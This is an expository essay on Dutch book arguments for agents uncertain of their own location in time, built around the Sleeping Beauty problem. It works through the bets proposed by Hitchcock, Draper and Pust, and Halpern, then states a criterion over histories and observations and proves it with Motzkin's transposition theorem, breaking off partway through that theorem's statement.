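# Dutch book criteria for agents who are uncertain where they are

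## Dutch books, histories and the Sleeping Beauty problem

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent when a bookmaker offers it, that together lose the agent money however the world turns out. If an agent's credences (its degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) would lead it to accept a Dutch book, philosophers count that as evidence of a fault in the credences. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" and to Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s.

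The Dutch book test is fairly simple to apply when an agent is uncertain only about what the world is like. It is harder to apply when the agent is also uncertain about where it is or what time it is, because the agent may then be offered the same bet twice without knowing it. Most of the literature on this difficulty uses one example, the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes either once or twice and cannot tell one waking from another.

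### Bets that lose in every case

A bet has a stake S, which the buyer receives if some claim is true, and a price qS, which the buyer pays either way. The buyer's net gain is S − qS if the claim is true and −qS if it is false, so an agent with credence p in the claim expects to gain (p − q)S. The agent therefore considers the bet fair when q equals p and favourable at any lower price. This assumes that the agent cares only about the money and values each dollar equally.

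In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Peterson considers an agent with credence 0.5 that it will rain today and credence 0.6 that it will not. The agent regards 50 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it stays dry. The two bets together cost $1.10 and exactly one of them pays, so an agent who buys both loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. The bookmaker needs no opinion about the weather to make this profit. If the two credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the same two bets from the agent for 90 cents and collected the dollar.

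A bookmaker can exploit an agent whose credences in a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. That they should is one of the rules of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how a bookmaker can exploit a breach of any of the others in the same way. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if an agent's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Under the agent's own probabilities, each fair bet has an expected gain of zero, so the sum of the bets does too, and a total that averages zero over the possible worlds cannot be negative in every one.

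The loss is hypothetical. An agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and Alan Hájek points out that someone with faulty credences is equally open to a set of bets that guarantees a gain. For reasons like these, many philosophers treat the sure loss as a symptom of a kind of inconsistency. The agent in the rain example values a guaranteed dollar at $1.10 when it is split into two bets.

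A bookmaker can also spread the bets over time. David Lewis devised the standard construction, which works against an agent whose planned responses to evidence do not match its present conditional credences. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that tonight's forecast will predict rain and, conditional on that forecast, credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow. But the agent plans to have credence 0.4 in rain after hearing such a forecast. Before the forecast, the bookmaker sells the agent three bets, each at a price the agent considers fair.

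| Bet | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 if the forecast does not predict rain |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 if the forecast predicts rain |

The agent has now paid 0.70. If the forecast does not predict rain, bet 2 returns 0.60 and the agent has lost 0.10. If the forecast predicts rain, bet 3 returns 0.20, and the bookmaker then pays the agent 0.40, the new fair price, for a promise of 1 if it rains. That promise cancels bet 1 exactly. The agent has paid 0.70 and received 0.60, so it has again lost 0.10. Its credences obeyed the rules of probability at every moment, but the bookmaker profited from the gap between 0.6 before the forecast and 0.4 after it.

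### Worlds and histories

In the forecast example, every bet concerned what the world is like. Other beliefs concern where or when one is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares them to the "you are here" arrow on a map. A person may have the whole map right and still not know where the arrow goes. In one of its examples, from John Perry, a professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. The change in his behavior shows that something in his beliefs has changed, even though his picture of the day's events is the same.

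Lewis gave an extreme example of this, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and no further fact about the world would help them find out, because they already know them all.

A *world* is a complete course of events that doesn't specify where the agent is in it. A *history* is a world together with the agent's present place in it. Philosophers usually call a history a centred world and represent it as a world, a time and an individual. Its counterpart in game theory is a decision node, a point in the game at which a player has to choose. "The coin landed Heads" is a proposition about the world, so it has the same truth value at every history within a given world. "It is Monday" is a self-locating proposition,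 which can be true at some histories and false at others within the same world.

An agent's *observation* at a history is all the information it has there, including its memories and its knowledge of the rules of its situation. The agent cannot distinguish two histories with the same observation. All the histories that share an observation form an *information set*, a term from game theory. They may lie in different worlds, as in ordinary uncertainty about how a coin landed, or in the same world at different times.

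Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change on this account beyond replacing worlds with histories. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, partly disagreed. He found at least one new question, which is how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when some of them are about its own place in the world.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

On Sunday some researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday however it lands, and again on Tuesday only if it lands Tails. Before she goes back to sleep on Monday, they give her a drug that erases her memory of having been awake. Nothing in the room shows what day it is, and Beauty knows all these rules throughout. The experiment ends on Wednesday, when she wakes in a room that looks different, so she cannot confuse that waking with the others.

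| | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | awake | awake |
| Tuesday | asleep | awake |

When Beauty wakes during the experiment, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads?

Elga's short paper brought the problem to philosophers' attention, but he did not invent it. Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave it its name. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published a version in 1997, in an article on games of imperfect recall (games in which players may forget what they once knew or did). They gave reasons for two different answers and declined to choose between them. Elga remarked that the drug is only a convenience, since all that matters is that Beauty believes the rules to be as stated. Writers on the problem also agree that the researchers may toss the coin on Monday night instead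 of Sunday without changing the problem, because they need the result only when they decide about Tuesday.

There are two worlds, Heads and Tails. Three histories share the observation Beauty has on waking: Monday in the Heads world, Monday in the Tails world and Tuesday in the Tails world. The last two belong to the same world, so the coin result and everything else that ever happens are the same in both, and they differ only in where Beauty is. Sunday evening adds a history in each world, with a different observation from the one on waking, because on Sunday she knows what day it is.

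An information set can also include some of the days in a world and leave out others. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) describes a variant in which Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, and the researchers toss two coins. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. The observation "I see Heads" then occurs at four histories: both days in the world where both coins land Heads, and one day in each of the two worlds where the coins differ. The other day in each of those two worlds belongs to the information set for "I see Tails".

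In the original problem, suppose that shortly after Beauty wakes on Monday, the researchers tell her what day it is. The main positions differ on her credence in Heads before and after they tell her.

| Position | Credence in Heads on waking | Credence in Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Single halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Thirders appeal to long-run frequency. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow a Heads toss. On their view, Beauty therefore gives each of the three histories a credence of 1/3. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday history and gives the other two a credence of 1/2 each.

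Halfers argue that Beauty learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. The single halfer, whose position Lewis defended in 2001, gives probability 1/2 to the Heads history and 1/4 to each of the two Tails histories. Learning that it is Monday rules out one of the Tails histories, which raises the probability of Heads to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

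A double halfer accepts the first step but rejects the second. On this view, a credence about the world should change only when the evidence rules out a possible world. "It is Monday" rules out neither Heads nor Tails, so the credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

The names refer to methods of calculation more than to numbers. For example, in a game devised by James Shaw, Tails leads to four wakings instead of two, and a thirder has credence 1/5 in Heads. There are also positions besides these three. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argued that the usual defences of 1/2 and of 1/3 are both mistaken and proposed a hybrid of the two. The dispute continues, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) is a recent defence of the halfer position.

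### Policies and decision theories

Each of the three positions gives Beauty credences that obey the rules of probability on Sunday, on waking and on learning that it is Monday. By the converse theorem, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any of them from bets that she takes only once and all at the same moment. Any Dutch book against one of the positions must therefore depend on how its credences at different observations fit together, or on Beauty taking a bet more than once.

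The forecast example has the first of these features. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookmaker's profit is certain only because the agent has settled in advance what it will believe if the forecast predicts rain. The bookmaker could not plan a sure profit against an agent that followed no rule and simply found itself with a new credence, because the bookmaker has to know the agent's response to every possible observation.

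The second feature is that memory loss leaves Beauty with the same information at both Tails wakings, so she has no basis for accepting a bet on one day and rejecting it on the other. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, therefore assigns her one action for each information set, which she takes at every history in the set. So if she accepts a bet on waking, she accepts it once if the coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails.

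A bookmaker exploits an agent's *policy*, a rule that assigns an act, or a probability of each act, to every observation. This policy depends on a *credence policy*, a rule that assigns to every observation a probability distribution over the histories that include it. *This is tricky. What do we want to use probabilities for?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls this a "probability policy". The thirder and the two kinds of halfer disagree about which credence policy Beauty should have. Christopher Hitchcock's argument for 1/3, which combines a bet on Sunday with a bet at each waking, concerns such a policy, and the general test for Dutch books likewise applies to all of an agent's observations at once.

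Which bets Beauty will accept depends on more than her credences, because she may be offered the same bet on another day and has to decide what her present choice implies about her choice then. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) explains how two theories of rational choice handle this.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) rates an act by what it causes. Accepting a bet today does not cause Beauty to accept it on the other day, so she counts only the gain or loss from today's bet.

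*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) rates an act by the outcome an agent would expect on learning that she had chosen it. If Beauty accepts a bet today, she expects that, if the coin landed Tails, she accepts it on the other day too, so she counts the gains or losses from both days.

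## Repeated bets and the bookmaker's information

To check whether a set of bets guarantees a loss, we add up the agent's gains and losses in each world. This is straightforward if she takes each bet once. But if Beauty buys a $10 bet on Heads and the coin landed Tails, she may buy the same bet again when she wakes on the other day. She could therefore lose $10 or $20 in total, and the proposition "the coin landed Heads" doesn't determine which.

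Let X(b, w) be the net gain from taking bet b once in world w, and let n(b, w) be the number of times the agent takes it there. The agent's total in world w is the sum of n(b, w) × X(b, w) over all the bets. The usual test assumes that every n is 1. If a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet each time she wakes and she always accepts, n is 1 in the Heads world and 2 in the Tails world. If he offers it only on Mondays, n is 1 in both. The same credences can be safe under one arrangement and exploitable under another, so a test stated only in terms of propositions is incomplete.

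### Hitchcock's book against halfers

*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) gives the best-known Dutch book against halfers. Before Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, the bookmaker sells her a bet for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands Tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet for $10 that pays $20 if the coin landed Heads. A halfer has credence 1/2 in Heads both on Sunday and whenever she wakes, so she considers both prices fair.

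| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Waking bet, each time she takes it | +10 | −10 |
| Total if the waking bet counts once | −5 | +5 |
| Total if it counts at every waking | −5 | −5 |

If the waking bet counts once, Beauty has made an ordinary gamble, losing $5 on Heads and gaining $5 on Tails. She is sure to lose only if the bet counts at every waking. At a fair price, she is indifferent between accepting and declining, so Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, adds a tiny amount to her side of each bet. She then prefers to accept and still loses almost $5.

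The same method works against any credence in Heads above 1/3. Suppose Beauty's credence in Heads on waking is p and the waking bet pays S. At her fair price, she gains (1 − p)S if the coin landed Heads. If it landed Tails, she loses pS at each waking, or 2pS in all. Let the Sunday bet lose her y on Heads and gain her y on Tails. She then loses in both worlds if y is more than (1 − p)S and less than 2pS. Such a y exists whenever p is greater than 1/3. In Hitchcock's case p is 1/2 and S is 20, so any y between 10 and 20 works, and he chose 15. If p is less than 1/3, the bookmaker takes the other side of both bets. If p is exactly 1/3, the two limits are equal, so no y works.

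The factor of 2 in this calculation comes entirely from counting the waking bet twice on Tails. If the bet were counted once, the limits would be (1 − p)S and pS, and the only safe credence would be 1/2.

On Tails, Beauty's two waking bets have cost her $20 by the time she leaves on Wednesday, whether or not she remembers both. The dispute is over whether a halfer would take these bets and, if she does, whether the loss shows anything about her credences. Hitchcock's argument depends on her following CDT and considering only the bet in front of her. A halfer who follows EDT declines the waking bet, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends halfers by rejecting CDT for this problem.

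### Credences and betting odds

Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree with Hitchcock that 1/3 is the only credence that avoids a Dutch book if Beauty bets in line with her credences, but they deny that she should bet that way. Odds reflect credences only when other things are equal. Known exceptions include agents who don't value money in proportion to its amount and agents who know less than the bookmaker. Bradley and Leitgeb propose another exception for cases in which the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the agent cannot tell which bet she is facing.

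Their first example involves forged money. After a fair coin toss, a bookmaker offers an agent a bet that the coin landed Heads. They are betting with real money if it landed Tails, but if it landed Heads, someone has replaced all their banknotes with forgeries that neither of them can detect. An agent who knows about this arrangement should refuse the bet at any odds, because she can lose real money but can win only worthless paper. Yet the offer looks the same either way, so it gives her no reason to move her credence in Heads from 1/2.

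In Bradley and Leitgeb's second example, the agent seems to receive two offers, one after the other, of an even-money bet on Heads with stake s. If the coin landed Tails, both offers are real. If it landed Heads, one is real and the other is a hallucination, and she doesn't know which comes first. Bradley and Leitgeb divide her credence equally among four possibilities.

| Possibility | Credence | Gain from accepting |
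|---|---|---|
| Tails, first real bet | 1/4 | −s |
| Tails, second real bet | 1/4 | −s |
| Heads, real bet | 1/4 | +s |
| Heads, hallucinated bet | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected gain is −s/4, so she should decline. She would need to win 2s on Heads to break even. An agent with credence 1/3 in Heads would normally ask for those odds, but her own credence is 1/2.

Bradley and Leitgeb think Sleeping Beauty differs only slightly from the hallucination case. They replace the hallucination with sleep and add amnesia so that the agent can't tell a second offer from a first. They argue that Beauty should then bet as if her credence in Heads were 1/3, but that this gives her no reason to have that credence.

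A thirder can reply that replacing the hallucination with sleep greatly changes the case. In the hallucination case, each world contains two histories with the same observation, so a thirder's credence in Heads is also 1/2. In Sleeping Beauty, the Heads world contains only one, because Beauty sleeps through Tuesday. If we remove the last row of the table and divide the credence equally among the other three, the break-even winnings are still 2s, but the credence in Heads is now 1/3, so the odds and the credence agree. Bradley and Leitgeb challenge Hitchcock to name some information that Beauty has and the hallucinating agent lacks. The thirder answers that Beauty is awake, which rules out its being Tuesday after a Heads toss. A halfer won't accept this, since Beauty knew in advance that she would wake at least once.

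Their explanation of why a halfer would decline the waking bet also has a problem. They say that Beauty adds the expected value of the Monday bet, which is zero, to that of the Tuesday bet, which is negative, but those are the bets' values when she considers them on Sunday. When she wakes, a halfer has credence 1/2 in the Heads history and 1/4 in each Tails history. Her expected gain from Hitchcock's waking bet is then 10/2 − 10/4 − 10/4 = 0, so she is still willing to take it. She has a reason to decline only if she also counts the bet she takes on the other day, which a causal decision theorist doesn't do. The hallucinating agent, by contrast, has a reason to decline even if she considers only the current offer.

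Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, also disagrees with Bradley and Leitgeb, arguing that a halfer who follows CDT does take the losing bets and is rational to do so. In his version, the waking bet costs $40 and pays $100 on Heads. Always accepting it gains $60 on Heads and loses $80 on Tails, for an average loss of $10. But on any one waking, accepting is worth $10 more to a halfer than declining, whatever she does on the other day. A further bet, which costs $65 and pays $140 on Tails, turns the average loss into a sure loss of $5.

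Schwarz compares Beauty to a person playing a game with a clone. Each has a box, and a coin toss determines whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A player who opens a full box keeps the money, but each player must pay $40 for every empty box either of them opens. Opening is better for each player whatever the other does, but if both open, each can expect to lose $10. Schwarz thinks Beauty is in the same position, because she controls only her present choice. A commenter objected that one clone needn't care about the other's losses, whereas Beauty bears all of hers. Schwarz replied that this makes no difference as long as the payoffs are the same, and the commenter agreed that they are. If Schwarz is right, Hitchcock's bookmaker can take a halfer's money without revealing any inconsistency in what she believes or wants.

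Halfers can also accept that Beauty should bet at odds that differ from her credences. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, describes a game in which Beauty guesses the result each time she wakes and wins $1 for each correct guess. On average, always guessing Tails earns $1 and always guessing Heads earns 50 cents. Halpern says that Beauty should therefore guess Tails even if she considers the two results equally likely. According to *Bayesian Beauty*, philosophers now often accept that halfers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs.

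### Moving the second bet to a known Monday

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, found Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they had serious worries of their own about Hitchcock's argument and constructed a new Dutch book to avoid them. As Conitzer explains their objection, Hitchcock's book fails against a halfer who follows EDT because she refuses the waking bet.

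In Draper and Pust's version, someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before the bookmaker offers her the second bet. This leaves two histories she could be at, one in each world, and she will take the second bet exactly once however the coin landed. Bradley and Leitgeb's objection no longer applies, because the number of bets does not depend on the coin. Briggs explains that Beauty's betting odds can now be expected to match her credences, since she has no other occasion to consider. The choice between CDT and EDT is therefore irrelevant.

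The target is the single halfer, whose credence in Heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Suppose the bookmaker sells her Hitchcock's Sunday bet and then, on Monday, a bet that costs $20 and pays $30 on Heads. She considers the Monday price fair because 2/3 of $30 is $20.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Bet on a known Monday | +10 | −20 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

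These are the same totals as in Hitchcock's Dutch book. His bookmaker collects the $20 loss on Tails in two $10 payments, and this bookmaker collects it all on Monday.

Conitzer points out that the new book doesn't work against every halfer. Double halfers and thirders both have credence 1/2 in Heads when they know it is Monday, so they would expect to lose $5 on the second bet and would decline it.

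Draper and Pust offer their Dutch book as an argument for 1/3, but it also needs the premise that when Beauty learns it is Monday, she should rule out Tuesday and rescale her remaining credences. If so, her credence in Heads can be 1/2 on Monday only if she gave the two Monday histories equal credence when she woke. If she also gave the two Tails histories equal credence, each of the three histories must have had credence 1/3. Double halfers reject the premise. But Hitchcock's book, which uses a repeated bet, works against a double halfer who follows CDT, so it still matters how repeated bets are counted.

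### Halpern's book against thirders

Thirders seem to be exploitable too. If Beauty is a thirder, her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 when she wakes, although waking doesn't rule out either world. In the forecast example, the bookmaker profited from this kind of gap between an agent's credences at two times. The drop also appears to break conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence. *Bayesian Beauty* notes a well-known result, published by Paul Teller in 1973, that an agent can avoid Dutch books over time only by planning to update by conditionalization.

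Halpern tries to exploit the gap with two bets. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 on Heads. On waking, she pays $20 for a bet that pays $30 on Tails. A thirder considers both prices fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +15 | −15 |
| Waking bet, each time it counts | −20 | +10 |
| Total if the waking bet counts once | −5 | −5 |
| Total if it counts at every waking | −5 | +5 |

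This is the reverse of Hitchcock's case. Beauty is sure to lose if the waking bet counts once, but she makes $5 on Tails if it counts at every waking. To exploit her, the bookmaker must find a way to make the two Tails wakings produce only one bet.

Halpern's bookmaker offers the waking bet every time Beauty wakes, but it applies only once per experiment. If the coin landed Tails and she accepted twice, she pays $20 once and receives $30 once, and they settle at the end. Halpern concedes that the bet is somewhat nonstandard but says it is not difficult to decide when it applies. He calls it fair to an agent with credence 2/3 in Tails.

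Nobody deceives Beauty here, since she knows the rule and receives the same offer at every waking. The weak point is the claim that the bet is fair. If she accepts twice on Tails, she earns $10 in total, instead of the $20 she would earn under ordinary rules. A thirder who allows for this will not pay $20. If she counts half of the single payment toward each acceptance, she will pay at most $15, the same as a halfer. Settling only some of the bets thus changes the odds at which any given credence is safe.

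Briggs presents Halpern's argument differently, as a book in which the bookmaker makes his second offer only on Monday. Hitchcock had already discussed a book like this, with the same stakes, to show why such an argument fails. If the coin lands Tails, the second offer produces only one bet because the bookmaker doesn't repeat it on Tuesday. The objection is that his offers depend on which day it is, which Beauty doesn't know.

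### What the bookmaker may know

A bookmaker who knows more than his customers can make money from almost any of them. In Briggs's example, a bookmaker sells $5 tickets that pay $10 if they correctly predict tomorrow's weather. He sells tickets on rain if tomorrow will be dry, and tickets on no rain if it will rain. An agent with credence 1/2 in rain considers either ticket fair, but is certain to lose $5. There may be nothing wrong with her credence, because she loses by not knowing how the bookmaker chooses which tickets to sell.

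Hitchcock's solution was to put the bookmaker through the same experiment. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and takes the same drug. On waking, he can't tell whether he has already sold her a bet, so he has to offer the same one every time he wakes. Hitchcock's book against halfers still works under this restriction, but the Monday-only book against thirders fails because the bookmaker doesn't know which day it is and so can't limit his offers to Monday.

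Conitzer, however, applies the restriction to the whole process that produces the offers, rather than to the bookmaker's own knowledge. That process may not use any information that Beauty lacks. Crediting Hitchcock with the point, Conitzer imagines a bookmaker who doesn't know what day it is but whom someone else keeps away from Beauty on Tuesdays. Beauty then receives the same bets as if the bookmaker had known the day. Briggs observes that a bookmaker could deceive an agent without meaning to, and that what matters is whether his behavior matches her expectations.

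One can check for a breach by telling Beauty the bookmaker's entire strategy on Sunday and seeing whether her decisions change. With Hitchcock's book, a halfer who follows CDT still accepts each offer and loses $5, even though she knows which offers are coming. Conitzer regards this as perhaps the strongest reason to think that such a loss indicates some irrationality. With the Monday-only book, disclosure changes her decision, because she can then infer from the offer that it is Monday.

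### An offer made only on Monday

Suppose that on Sunday the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her $13 on Heads and loses her $12 on Tails. Her credence in Heads is 1/2, so she expects to gain 50 cents and accepts. When she wakes on Monday, he offers her a bet that loses her $15 on Heads and wins her $10 on Tails. If she wakes on Tuesday, he offers her no bet.

A thirder who ignores the bookmaker's rule about when to offer the bet will use her credence of 1/3 in Heads. She calculates an expected gain of 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 15, or about $1.67, and accepts.

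| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +13 | −12 |
| Monday | −15 | +10 |
| Tuesday | asleep | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She has lost $2 however the coin landed. If the bookmaker had also made the offer on Tuesday, her total on Tails would have been −12 + 10 + 10, a gain of $8, so she would not have faced a sure loss.

Now suppose that Beauty knows the rule. The offer is part of her observation, so the three waking histories no longer share the same observation. She observes that she is awake and has an offer on Monday in either world, and that she is awake and has no offer on Tuesday in the Tails world.

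When the offer arrives, she can rule out Tuesday. This leaves the two Monday histories, which a thirder considers equally likely, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. The second bet now has an expected value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 15 = −$2.50, so she declines it. She has only her Sunday bet, which gains $13 on Heads and loses $12 on Tails, so the bookmaker has no Dutch book.

Beauty may also be unsure which rule the bookmaker follows. Suppose she gives probability r to his offering the bet only on Monday and 1 − r to his offering it at every waking, independently of the coin. A Heads world then contains one offer and a Tails world contains 2 − r offers on average. A thirder's credence in Heads, given an offer, is 1/(3 − r), which rises from 1/3 when r is 0 to 1/2 when r is 1. With these stakes, she accepts the second bet if r is less than 1/2. She loses $2 if the bookmaker offers it only on Monday,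 but gains $8 on Tails if he offers it at every waking. She doesn't lose in every world she considers possible, so the bets are not a Dutch book against her.

An offer can also carry information about the coin without revealing the day. In another of Halpern's games, Beauty receives one offer per experiment, and on Tails an adversary chooses Monday for it with probability q and Tuesday otherwise. A thirder starts with equal credence in the three waking histories. The probability of an offer is 1 at Monday-Heads, q at Monday-Tails and 1 − q at Tuesday-Tails. These add up to 2, so her credence in Heads given an offer is 1/2, whatever q is. A Tails world contains one waking without an offer and a Heads world contains none, so receiving an offer is evidence for Heads.

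### Two requirements

Unlike the test over propositions, a Dutch book test for an agent in Beauty's position must count a bet at every history where the agent takes it. It must also require the bookmaker to make the same offer at all histories that the agent cannot distinguish.

The bookmaker may still offer different bets depending on what the agent observes. In one of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes in a white, black or grey room, and the bookmaker offers a bet in the white and black rooms but never in the grey one. This is fair because she can see the color of the room as well as he can. Draper and Pust's second bet is also fair, because Beauty already knows that it is Monday when he offers it.

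If every bet pays in full each time, these requirements determine the agent's total in any world. The total is the sum of her gains and losses, over all the histories in that world, from the bets she accepts given her observation at each history. In Hitchcock's book, the Heads world contains Sunday and one waking, so her total is −15 + 10 = −5. The Tails world contains Sunday and two wakings, so her total is 15 − 10 − 10 = −5.

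## The criterion stated over histories and observations

A bookmaker who meets these two requirements chooses one contract for each observation, and the contract fixes what the agent gains or loses at each history where she accepts it. One number per history therefore describes his whole plan. Whether any plan can exploit the agent depends on whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution, and an exact test for that has existed since the 1930s.

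### Bets as numbers on histories

Suppose there are finitely many histories. Each history c belongs to a world w(c) and has an observation o(c). The agent's credence policy q assigns c probability q(c|i) when her observation is i. This probability is 0 if c has a different observation, and the probabilities at each i add up to 1. Her credences therefore obey the rules of probability at every moment, and the test concerns only how her credences at different moments relate to one another.

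Let b(c) be her gain, net of the price, if she accepts the bookmaker's contract at c, and let b(c) be 0 if he offers none there. The contract's payoff can vary among histories with the same observation. For example, "This pays $10 if today is Monday" is the same offer on both days, although it pays on only one of them. The bookmaker needs only one contract per observation, because he can combine several into one.

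A causal decision theorist counts only the gain or loss from the present contract. She accepts it at observation i if its expected gain is not negative:

sum of q(c|i) × b(c) over all histories c with observation i ≥ 0

A plan b is *acceptable* if this condition holds at every observation. The agent's total in a world v, B(v), is the sum of b(c) over the histories in v. A Dutch book is an acceptable plan for which B(v) is negative in every *populated* world, meaning one that contains at least one history. In a world where she never exists, she makes no bets, so her total is 0. If the definition required a loss in such worlds, there could be no Dutch book against an agent who might never have existed, whatever she believed.

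The definition lets her accept bets to which she is indifferent, but requiring her to prefer accepting them would not change whether a Dutch book exists. Given a Dutch book, the bookmaker can add a small amount to every b(c), as Briggs did with Hitchcock's book, so that she prefers to accept each contract. Because there are only finitely many histories, a small enough addition leaves every total negative.

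Suppose Beauty wakes with a hunch that it is probably Monday. She divides her credence unevenly between the two Tails histories, and the bookmaker offers her one contract each time she wakes.

| | Monday, Heads | Monday, Tails | Tuesday, Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Gain from the contract | −$1 | +$2 | −$4 |

Her expected gain is −1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 0, so she accepts. If the coin landed Heads, she accepts once and loses $1. If it landed Tails, she accepts twice, winning $2 on Monday and losing $4 on Tuesday, for a total loss of $2. The bookmaker therefore has a Dutch book that uses a single observation and no Sunday bet.

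### The theorem

Let m be a probability distribution over the populated worlds. For each observation i, let M(i) be the sum of m(w(c')) over all histories c' with observation i. Each world w contributes m(w) to this sum once for every time i occurs in it. If m gave the probabilities of the worlds, M(i) would be the expected number of times the agent has observation i.

**Theorem.** There is no Dutch book against q exactly when some probability distribution m over the populated worlds satisfies

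q(c|i) × M(i) = m(w(c))

for every observation i and every history c with that observation.

If M(i) is positive, her credence in a history is the weight of its world divided by M(i). If M(i) is 0, every world in which i occurs has weight 0, so both sides of the equation are 0 and the credences at i can be anything.

The easiest way to apply the condition by hand is to compare ratios. When two histories share an observation and M(i) is positive, the ratio of their credences must equal the ratio of their worlds' weights. Two such histories in the same world must therefore have equal credences. Beauty's hunch breaks this rule, since she gives 1/2 to one Tails history and 1/6 to the other. The equations hold for both Tails histories only if M(i) is 0, but then Heads and Tails both have weight 0, so m is not a probability distribution.

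In many familiar cases, no observation occurs twice in the same world. M(i) is then the total weight of the worlds in which i occurs, and the condition becomes ordinary conditionalization, which rules out the worlds where i never occurs and rescales the rest. According to *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, the most popular philosophical account of updating self-locating beliefs starts from a similar assumption, that the agent gives probability 0 to worlds where her evidence is true more than once. The theorem also covers the worlds that this account sets aside. In the simplest case, with one observation and one history per world, M(i) is 1 and q equals m, so every probability distribution satisfies the criterion. This is the setting of the basic argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, which concerns only whether degrees of belief obey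 the axioms of probability.

An agent can fail the test even when her credences at each observation look reasonable. Suppose researchers draw one of three cards and wake Beauty once in each of two rooms, erasing her memory in between. Card A leads to the red and blue rooms, card B to the red and white rooms, and card C to the white and blue rooms. In the red room she has credence 2/3 in card A and 1/3 in card B. In the white room she has 2/3 in B and 1/3 in C, and in the blue room 2/3 in C and 1/3 in A.

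The red room requires m(A) to be twice m(B), the white room requires m(B) to be twice m(C), and the blue room requires m(C) to be twice m(A). Together these make m(A) eight times itself, so all three weights are 0, no m exists, and the bookmaker can exploit her.

| | Card A | Card B | Card C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract in the red room | +$1 | −$2 | not there |
| Contract in the white room | not there | +$1 | −$2 |
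| Contract in the blue room | −$2 | not there | +$1 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Each contract has an expected gain of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, so she accepts all of them and loses $1 whichever card the researchers drew. If they closed the blue room and woke her only in the other two, the same credences would be safe, because weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for A, B and C would match her credences in both rooms.

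### Motzkin's transposition theorem

The proof uses a result from T. S. Motzkin's doctoral thesis, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Motzkin transposition theorem* calls a milestone in the development of linear inequalities.

Suppose each requirement on a list is that a certain weighted sum of the same unknown numbers is positive, or that it is at least 0. Motzkin's theorem is that either some choice of numbers meets every requirement, or one can multiply the requirements by non-negative weights and add them up so that all the unknowns cancel, leaving the contradiction 0 > 0, but not both.

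For example, no three numbers satisfy x − y > 0, y − z > 0 and z − x ≥ 0. Adding the three requirements, each with weight 1, cancels x, y and z and leaves 0 > 0.

One half of the theorem is easy. If some numbers meet every requirement, they also satisfy any sum of the requirements with non-negative weights, so no such sum can be a contradiction. The surprising half is that whenever the requirements have no solution, some such sum is a contradiction.

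Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, states the theorem with matrices. Let each row of a matrix A hold the coefficients of a requirement that must be strictly positive, and each row of a matrix B those of a requirement that must be at least 0. Then exactly one of the following is true:

1. There is a vector x for which every entry of Ax is positive and every entry of Bx is at least 0.
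2. There are non-negative vectors p and r, with p not entirely 0, for which pA + rB = 0.

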